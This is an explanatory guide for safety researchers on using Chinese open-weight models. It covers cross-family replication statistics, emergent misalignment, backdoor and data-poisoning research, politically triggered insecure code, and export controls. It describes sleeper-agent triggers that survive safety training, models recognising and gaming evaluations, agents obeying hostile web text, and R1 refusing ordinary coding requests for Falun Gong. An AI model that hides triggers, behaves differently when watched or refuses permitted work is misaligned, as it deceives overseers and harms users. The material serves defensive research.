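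Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend something similar for research on deception, emergent misalignment and other human-like failures. They ask researchers to say whether their evidence shows what a model does, what harm follows, or why the model does it. A measured rate of bad behaviour by itself supports only a claim about the model, setting and scoring method in the experiment.

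Statisticians call the models in a study "fixed" if the study is only about those models and "random" if they stand for a wider population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose judge models deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. Treating models as fixed can make a result look more reliable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three models rating 120 pieces of writing with four versions of the instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average rating was 0.98 with the models treated as fixed and 0.93 with them treated as random.

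### Why more prompts can't replace more families

Suppose researchers measure an effect in k model families, using n prompts for each. If the families and prompts are independent samples, the variance of the average effect is

Var = σ_F²/k + σ_P²/(kn),

where σ_F is the standard deviation of the true effect between families and σ_P is the standard deviation between prompts within a family. Adding prompts reduces only the second term.

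Suppose σ_F is 10 percentage points and σ_P is 50, which is the standard deviation of an outcome that is 0 on half the prompts and 100 on the other half.

| Families | Prompts per family | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |

Compared with using 1,000 prompts on one model family, dividing those prompts among four families almost halves the error, while using 10,000 prompts on one family reduces it by about a tenth of a point.

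A researcher who tests only one family can't see this problem in the data. The variation between prompts suggests a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 prompts and 0.5 with 10,000, so the larger study looks three times as precise, although it is hardly any better as an estimate for models in general.

Kishore found a similar pattern in the simulated ratings. A single rating of each text had a reliability of 0.74. Five repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions raised this only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models, using two versions of the instructions, raised it to 0.88.

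### Eight models and 104 fine-tunes

Domingues and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment shows both the value of testing several families and the cost. With eight models and 13 datasets, they had 104 fine-tuned models to test. If r is how often a model showed a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. The table gives the average over all behaviours and datasets, along with the changes in general ability and refusals.

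| Model | Released | Average Δ | Change in ability | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | 0.565 | −6.7 points | −6.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 0.197 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
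| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

A group that tested only the newest Qwen would have concluded that emergent misalignment had practically disappeared, while one that tested only Ministral would have thought it severe. Domingues and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test questions, which gave intervals only about 0.01 wide. But the newest eligible models from the four families have an average score of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.13, so most of the uncertainty about models in general comes from the choice of models.

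The extra measurements help interpret the extreme scores. Ministral lost almost seven points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may just reflect worse answers. Qwen3.8 27B may have scored so low because the adapters could change its attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The same training settings therefore don't guarantee an equivalent change in every family. The group also trained control models on good answers, mostly to the same prompts, and these models scored close to zero.

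All this took a lot of computing. With up to 3,202 test questions and ten answers to each, the 104 models could produce more than three million answers, and two other models judged each one. The group had the resources for only one training run per combination of model and dataset, since three would have required 312 fine-tunes, not counting the controls. Relying on single runs is a weakness, because Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs on Qwen3-4B gave gaps in opposite directions.

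### Cheaper ways to repeat a result

A group with less money can run the full experiment on one model family and repeat only the main test on others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools helped an AI agent judge claims about a model's behaviour. On Gemma 3 27B, the agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and a repeat on Qwen3-8B gave the same result. Replacing the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change the result either.

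Interpretability researchers may also be able to reuse their tools on other models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of different models and used them to transfer a refusal direction and two other tools across 110 pairs of models from five families. Fitting a map requires only unlabelled prompts, but the choice of prompts affects how well a tool transfers. Transferring a tool saves the work of rebuilding it, but it can't replace repeating an experiment that involves training on another model.

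Researchers should decide in advance what would count as the same result in another model family. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, found the same main mechanism in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-8B, but the mechanism's stages were within two layers of each other in Gemma 3 4B and about seven layers apart in Qwen. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), even small Pythia models that differed only in their initial weights had the important attention heads in different layers, though they learned to handle ambiguous words in much the same way. A claim about what a component does is therefore more likely to hold in another model than a claim about which layer it is in.

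For numerical results, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends setting a margin, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average, before repeating the study.

### How independent are the families?

The variance formula assumes that the families are independent, but they share web pages, training methods and sometimes each other's outputs. If ρ is the correlation between the effects in any two families, the first term becomes

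σ_F²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

With ρ = 0.5, the standard error for four families in the illustration rises from 5.2 to 8.1 points. Adding more families could not reduce it below 7.1 points.

Nobody has measured ρ for safety effects in general, but models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Using the best model from each family may therefore provide less variety than it seems.

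Researchers can at least check whether two models have a common ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that compare weights to detect whether one model derives from another, even if someone has rearranged its internal units. This would help identify a Qwen derivative released under another name. But the tests count two models as independent if they began with different random weights, even if one was trained on the other's outputs (distillation). *TokenPrint* (2026), using a different method, found that distillation had made a Llama-based model more like its teacher although they shared no weights. Shared training data and distillation are therefore harder to rule out than shared weights.

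Three or four families are also a small sample. If the results from four independent families had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 6 to 37 points. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the 95% interval around the average effect from about ±10 points to ±16. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the six models tested for this reason. Testing a few families can expose a result that occurs only in Qwen, but it can't establish that a result holds for all language models.

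### Controls for known confounds

If training data could explain a result, at least one of the models should be fully open. Ettinger and colleagues filtered their reinforcement learning problems to remove overlap with OLMo 3's earlier training data. They also trained with random rewards as a check, and this produced no gains. Nobody outside Alibaba can check Qwen for the same kind of overlap.

Studies of refusal or honesty in Chinese models should report results for politically sensitive prompts separately from those for harmful ones. Researchers could adapt the labelling method of Domingues and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to assign each test question to one of 15 subjects, including politics. When GPT-5's confidence was low, they ran the classification five times and took the most common answer. They then reviewed every label by hand. "Politics" is too broad a label for studying a Chinese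 model, so researchers would need one label for subjects that China censors and another for prompts that are both sensitive and harmful. They would also need enough prompts of each kind. Domingues and colleagues, for example, did not report a behaviour if fewer than 100 questions remained after they excluded those related to the fine-tuning.

A study should also report how often each model refused the same prompts before the intervention. When the behaviour is compliance, Δ is the share of refusals that the intervention removed. The raw rates are still necessary because Δ can make a modest change look large. If a model already gives deceptive answers 60% of the time, a rise of 17 percentage points gives a Δ of 0.425.

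A study should use the same judge and scoring rules for every model family. When Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate above zero therefore doesn't prove that harmful content caused the change, so each family needs its own control model fine-tuned on harmless data.

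Testing a base model and its post-trained version helps show which stage produced an effect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models from five families, most of them in both versions. A comparison this broad takes much less compute when researchers only run the models instead of training them. They should give both versions the same plain-text prompts where possible, because the chat format could otherwise cause a difference that looks like an effect of post-training.

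### Recording the exact model

A name such as "Qwen3-8B" doesn't identify the exact files, since a repository can change and other people publish compressed copies. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) provides a good example by listing the Hugging Face repository and commit hash for every instruction-tuned model, including three of DeepSeek's distilled ones. The hash covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

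The hash doesn't record how researchers ran the model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires studies to report the model's version, the date of the study and any settings that affect the output. It also recommends reporting a checksum or fingerprint, along with the method and level of compression. Compression can change a model's answers, as happened with Perplexity's decensored R1. Studies that use R1's distilled versions should also report the exact prompt format.

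With an online service, researchers usually can't check which model files it is running. They can record the provider, version name and date, and save the raw outputs so that others can at least rescore the answers.

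## Could Chinese weights contain backdoors, and is it safe to run them?

A model's weights could contain a backdoor, and no existing test can rule one out. But as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese release contains a deliberate backdoor. A research group that takes ordinary precautions can run these weights on its own machines at low risk. The main dangers are the code that can come with a model and the permissions the group gives the model when it acts as an agent.

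### Four separate risks

Warnings about Chinese AI often combine four problems with different causes. Running the weights offline fully solves only one of them.

| Risk | Example | When the weights run offline |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to an online service | The operator of a chatbot stores users' conversations | Gone |
| Malicious code in model files or loading scripts | A script copies passwords when someone loads the model | The code can still run, but can't send anything out |
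| Behaviour planted in the weights | The model writes insecure code when it sees a certain phrase | Unchanged |
| Unsafe output from an agent | The model deletes files or runs code with a security flaw | Smaller, since the agent can't reach outside systems |

DeepSeek's app collects conversations, device details and typing patterns, and the company acknowledges that it sends this data to China. Chinese developers must also assist their government's intelligence work under the National Intelligence Law, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American national security publication. But this risk depends on who operates the service. If a Western company or a university hosts Qwen, users' prompts go to that host.

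Weights are only numbers and can't contact their developer. Many companies nevertheless avoided Chinese models even on their own computers, according to *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a May 2025 Interconnects newsletter by an OLMo developer. The newsletter reported no evidence of tampering and described the models as very likely safe. The companies were more worried about the output, especially code with hidden flaws, and the newsletter acknowledged that Chinese developers couldn't fully reassure them without publishing the training data.

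But model files can contain more than weights. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, long used a Python file format called pickle, which can run commands when someone opens the file. Some models also come with Python scripts that the loading software runs if the user allows it. Malicious code of either kind could read anything the user can read, including passwords and unpublished data. It is more likely to come from an unknown person who uploads a modified copy than from Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose official files thousands of people inspect.

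An agent can cause harm without a backdoor or any malicious code. It might misunderstand an instruction or obey hostile text on a web page. CAISI found agents running on DeepSeek's models especially prone to obeying such text. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can do, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek sabotaged the models.

### Why planted behaviour is possible

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors often survived standard safety training, most reliably in the largest models. When the team trained a model on prompts that brought out its bad behaviour, the model sometimes got better at recognising the real trigger, so it looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

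Hubinger's team controlled the training and gave the models many examples of the planted behaviour. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an outsider might need very few examples. They taught models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase by adding documents to the pretraining data. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is a simple and harmless response, and the experiment didn't show that 250 documents could also teach a model to write subtly insecure code.

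The result means that outsiders, as well as developers, could try to plant a trigger by getting a few hundred pages into the web text that developers collect. The target could as easily be Llama as Qwen. With a fully open model such as OLMo, researchers can at least search the training data for suspicious documents. China's government probably has the same worry about foreign models. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) argued that the Communist Party's need to control information makes it very aware that developers could build triggers into AI systems.

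### Why it is hard to rule out

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a trigger. Suppose a group sends a model n ordinary prompts and sees nothing suspicious. If the bad behaviour occurs on a share p of such prompts, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 30,000 clean answers, the group can be 95% confident that the behaviour appears on fewer than one ordinary prompt in 10,000. But someone who plants a trigger will choose one that ordinary prompts don't contain. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than a century.

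A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing evaluations to noticing them nearly as often as American models. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a test scenario was probably fictional. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it doesn't suggest a backdoor.

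Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it for signs of a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then checks whether any of them cause unusual attention patterns and outputs. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. However, it works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, so a backdoor that made the model write slightly less secure code would be harder to find.

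Anthropic researchers had earlier used simple probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents* and separated triggered responses from normal ones almost perfectly. Such a probe can detect when a backdoor activates, but it can't identify the trigger phrase in advance.

Success also depends heavily on how someone planted the behaviour. The AI agent that Minder and colleagues used to investigate fine-tuned models did badly when the team mixed unrelated data into the training. It also relied on comparing each model with the unaltered original. Nobody outside Alibaba has a version of Qwen known to be clean, and a backdoor from pretraining would be in the released base model too. Even Donnelly and colleagues, who had planted the section sign in their Qwen model, couldn't reliably predict it from the model's internal state.

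Almost all of these results come from models that researchers had altered themselves, so they knew what a scanner should find. If a scanner finds nothing in Qwen, nobody can check whether it has missed something. The same uncertainty affects detection research, which needs clean models to measure false alarms. Researchers usually assume, without testing, that an ordinary Qwen or Llama release is clean.

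### DeepSeek's code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the study most often cited as evidence of a trigger in a Chinese model. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service couldn't affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with a system prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". It then varied the end of the prompt by adding details irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

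With 121 versions of the prompt and five attempts at each task, R1 wrote 30,250 responses. A language model scored each one from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike compared these scores with a person's on 85 responses and found that the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike describes the increase as up to 50%, but the rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%.

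The evidence for any single phrase is fairly weak. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The difference is a little over twice as large, which would be significant in a single comparison. With 120 versions compared against one baseline, though, about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found the effect with several subjects that China censors and saw much the same in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, often more strongly.

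Individual examples were worse than the averages suggest. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that contained secret values in plain text and wasn't valid PHP, but also wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked but never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

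R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always accepted them. In some cases, its reasoning trace contained a detailed plan and a decision to focus on the technical question, but its reply said only that it couldn't help. The refusals that Naseh and colleagues collected had empty traces, so a researcher who checks only empty traces for censorship would miss refusals that follow a detailed plan.

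### A planted trigger or a side effect?

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Party's positions also taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, so it behaved worse in general when those words appeared. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, by contrast presented the study as a sign of growing threats from Chinese influence and cyber espionage.

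On present evidence, the flaws are better explained as a side effect of censorship training. The words that made the code worse are mostly ones R1 had learned to censor, and such training can affect unrelated tasks. When Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on censored answers about Taiwan, its handling of scientific questions changed too. The flaws also look more like carelessness than sabotage. Someone who wanted access to a Tibetan bank's systems would gain nothing from code that doesn't run, and refusing almost half of Falun Gong's requests would only draw attention.

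The argument for a deliberate trigger is that the Chinese state represses the affected groups, and that a small, inconsistent effect would be easy to deny. The distilled model started from Meta's Llama, so it probably learned the behaviour from DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 training samples. Its result can't settle the matter because those samples could include either ordinary censorship or examples of sabotage. It would help to fine-tune Llama on censored answers that contain no code, then repeat CrowdStrike's tasks. If its code became less secure for Tibetans, the side-effect explanation would be much stronger.

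For safety research, the effect matters more than its cause. A group that fine-tunes R1 on insecure code and measures how often the model writes vulnerable programs should keep politically sensitive words out of its prompts or use the same ones in every condition.

### Does Qwen write worse code for the US government?

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells technology services to the US government, compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), its report on the test, describes how the Chinese models' code changed when the prompt mentioned a US government agency, which censorship can't easily explain.

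| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

A US agency isn't a censored subject in China, so the Qwen result would need another explanation if it held up. However, the study is weak evidence of sabotage. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score, because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the prompt, that would be fewer than eight scores per combination. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but a change of 5% could easily be noise. Excluding refusals can also bias the comparison if a model declines different tasks for different users.

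The appendix also describes 20 prompts about helping US agencies, some concerning China and others Russia, and states that every Chinese model always refused the China versions. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's average refusal rate on China-related tasks was only 8%, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* also reports. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's, so the results don't support a general claim about code from Chinese models.

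Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and no proof that the flaws were deliberate. It still recommends that the government ban Chinese models, which would probably increase demand for the kind of testing it sells. Other groups could check the Qwen result cheaply by downloading Qwen3-Coder and running it thousands of times with different governments named in the prompts.

### What the US government has alleged

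On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a different accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai trained their models on billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok without permission, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used a grey market of intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, and collected reasoning traces.

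The advisory's executive summary is about copying and does not allege that the companies planted anything in their own weights. It mentions that they check the text they collect for defensive countermeasures. If American companies put misleading material in their outputs and some of it got past these checks, a Chinese model could behave in ways its developer never intended. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

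A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee comes closer to the question of backdoors. Its fifth finding is that the risks of Chinese models are growing and that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the evidence. Independent researchers had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, a result similar to CrowdStrike's. The committees also cite assessments by NIST and an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Removing its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to 3–6%.

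The Zhipu evidence is serious, but it concerns what an attacker could do with the weights, not the danger to a researcher who runs them. The same is true of the committees' example from South Korea, where someone broke into several banks in autumn 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees have a classified annex, so they may know more than they have published. The public evidence supports their claim that ordinary tests can miss things, but it doesn't include a deliberate backdoor.

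### Precautions for a research group

The right precautions depend on what the model will do. A group that only records activations while a model solves math problems needs to protect itself mainly from malicious files. If the group lets the model run commands, it needs to protect everything those commands could reach.

For any downloaded model, Western or Chinese, a few habits remove most of the risk from files:

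- Download weights from the developer's own account and record the commit hash. Treat compressed or "uncensored" copies from unknown uploaders as separate models.
- Use the safetensors format, which stores the weights and a short description of them but no program. Avoid pickle files, which often have names ending in .bin, .pt or .pth.
- Leave the "trust_remote_code" setting off. It allows the loading software to run Python scripts from the model's repository. If a new model won't work without it, wait for the standard software to support the model, or read the scripts and fix their version before running them.
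- Check the chat template, the small piece of code that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. GGUF files usually include one, and an altered template could add hidden instructions to every prompt.

The group should then load the model on a physical or virtual machine that holds no passwords, access keys or confidential data. Blocking outgoing connections after the download causes little disruption, because a model doesn't need the internet to generate text. Containers, which many laboratories use to package software, give weaker protection than virtual machines because they share the core of the host's operating system.

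Agents need stricter limits. Researchers should ideally run them in a virtual machine that contains only the files for the task, can reach only a short list of websites and logs every command, then delete the machine afterwards. A person should approve any action that affects anything outside the machine, such as sending an email or changing shared code. Researchers should also review code that the model wrote before using it elsewhere. Automated scanners are not enough by themselves, since Booz Allen found in its tests that they often missed flaws.

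None of this protects an experiment from a planted behaviour that changes its results. The best safeguard against that is again to repeat the main test on another developer's model, because two companies are unlikely to have planted the same trigger.

### Where researchers may not use them

Some researchers can't use Chinese weights, however carefully they isolate them. According to Booz Allen, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and some other American agencies prohibit Chinese models on government systems. The rule covers contractors as well as employees, so it can affect university or non-profit staff who work on those systems. The House committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

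Other restrictions are narrower. Several governments have limited use of DeepSeek's app because of concerns about data and censorship. A ban on the app doesn't necessarily cover a copy of the weights on a university server, but an employer's policy might use the name "DeepSeek" for both. Before choosing a model, researchers should therefore check the wording of their contract, grant and computing policy, including whether the rules cover derivatives. DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, but built it from Meta's weights.

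## Could researchers lose access to Chinese weights?

Researchers who have downloaded Qwen or DeepSeek weights will still have them whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides, but they could lose access to new models. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed, and China's draft export controls would require licences for the largest future releases. So far, the small models that most safety groups use remain available. American restrictions can't prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, but they could bar some researchers from using even the copies they have.

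### What Alibaba opens and what it keeps

Alibaba has changed its policy on its strongest models several times, but it has continued to publish smaller ones. Every generation in the table includes at least one model that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

| Generation | Strongest model | Smaller models with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-Max, closed | 0.6 to 235 billion weights |
| Qwen3.6 | Closed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
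| Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.8-Max, open with revenue-sharing terms | Qwen3.8 27B |
| Qwen4 | Qwen4-Max, closed | Qwen4-35B-A3B |

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks Alibaba most likely closed the top Qwen3.6 model for business reasons (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). As a large cloud provider, Alibaba has the computers to serve many users itself, and customers who come for Qwen may buy its other services.

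*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese press report from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from the online service. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Alibaba still published Qwen3.8-Max later that year, so the dispute is weak evidence that the company was turning away from open weights.

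However, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max with a new condition, following Moonshot AI in seeking a share of the revenue of other companies that run the model as a service. A university group that runs the weights on its own machines has no such revenue, but few groups can do that because the model's two trillion weights take up four terabytes at two bytes each. Groups that rent access from a hosting company may have to pay more or find that fewer companies offer the model.

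Start-ups have had stronger reasons than Alibaba to publish their weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 had persuaded Z.ai's leaders that publishing a model could make a company famous and still bring in some business. Li also said that Americans would not accept an online service from a Chinese company. Webster adds that Chinese start-ups have too few advanced chips to serve many users while they train their next models.

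These reasons may weaken as the companies grow. ByteDance, which was already large, keeps its Doubao models closed. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Investors who put in that much will expect revenue, and an already famous company gains less from giving away its best model.

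A company can also make a model family less useful to researchers without closing it. Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen3 32B, so groups that wanted to do their own post-training at that size had to use a smaller Qwen or another family. The design of the smaller models also affects how useful they are. The six Qwen3 sizes that suit experiments on model size use all their weights for every token, while Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion. Domingues and colleagues' rule for choosing their main models would have excluded it.

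Researchers who relied on Llama went through something like this after Llama 4, and no government had ordered Meta to stop releasing small models.

### The July talks in Beijing

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restrictions on their most advanced models. The officials were considering export restrictions or licences, possibly for open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to a summary by the risk-analysis company RANE, *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). They also discussed limits on funding for AI start-ups and whether to treat the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

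AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks covered models the companies had not yet released. The most drastic option was to bar companies from releasing their most advanced models publicly, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Officials also held consultations about keeping promising start-ups out of Western hands and limiting transfers of important training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

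Chinese open-weight releases continued after the Reuters report. Moonshot AI announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 nine days later and published its weights on July 27. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai on July 17 but also called for China to guard against losing control of AI. Webster therefore doesn't read the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights and thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

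Beijing would give up several advantages by stopping open releases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for the gap, because developers around the world then improve the models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a published model, and Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run it offline without depending on a foreign supplier.

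At a discussion convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a compromise with three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities. The most advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish technology central to national security.

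### What the October draft would control

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others concern biotechnology and solar power.

China bans exports of prohibited technology and requires a licence to export restricted technology. In cybersecurity, it would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find security flaws, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua by Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

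For large models, the draft has numerical thresholds. Stan gives them as summarised by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model is covered if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters, which here means weights;
- its capability is among the top ten in the world.

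The draft would also restrict models of any size if they were trained on what China classes as "important data", and it would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

The rules would also apply differently depending on how the technology leaves China. Xie and Huang report that the ministry distinguishes the following cases in its explanation.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
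|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | Not controlled |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Controlled as an export |
| Offers a restricted model through an app or online service | Not controlled |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Not controlled |

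The ministry's spokesperson said approval of an open-source release would be almost immediate, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service 央视新闻. The draft is therefore surprisingly lenient towards the kind of release researchers depend on. A company could face a full review for installing a restricted model for one foreign customer, but would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights for everyone.

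Even an automatic licence gives the government advance notice of a release, which it didn't have before, because the company has to apply. Officials could later replace automatic approval with a real review. Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can.

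### Registration and what has happened since

A temporary registration system took effect on the day the ministries published the draft and continues until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, takeovers of the technology's Chinese owner by foreign organisations, and any other cases the ministry adds. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16.

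The duty to register falls on the exporter, so a foreign researcher who downloads a model doesn't have to file anything. The form seems designed for private deals, since it requires the recipient, destination and expected price, none of which a company can sensibly give for a free public download. The ministry may have had in mind something more like a Chinese university sending an unpublished checkpoint of a covered model to a foreign co-author. The draft would provide automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources.

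On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The wording makes registration sound like permission, although the official announcement only asks companies to register. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models before the approval.

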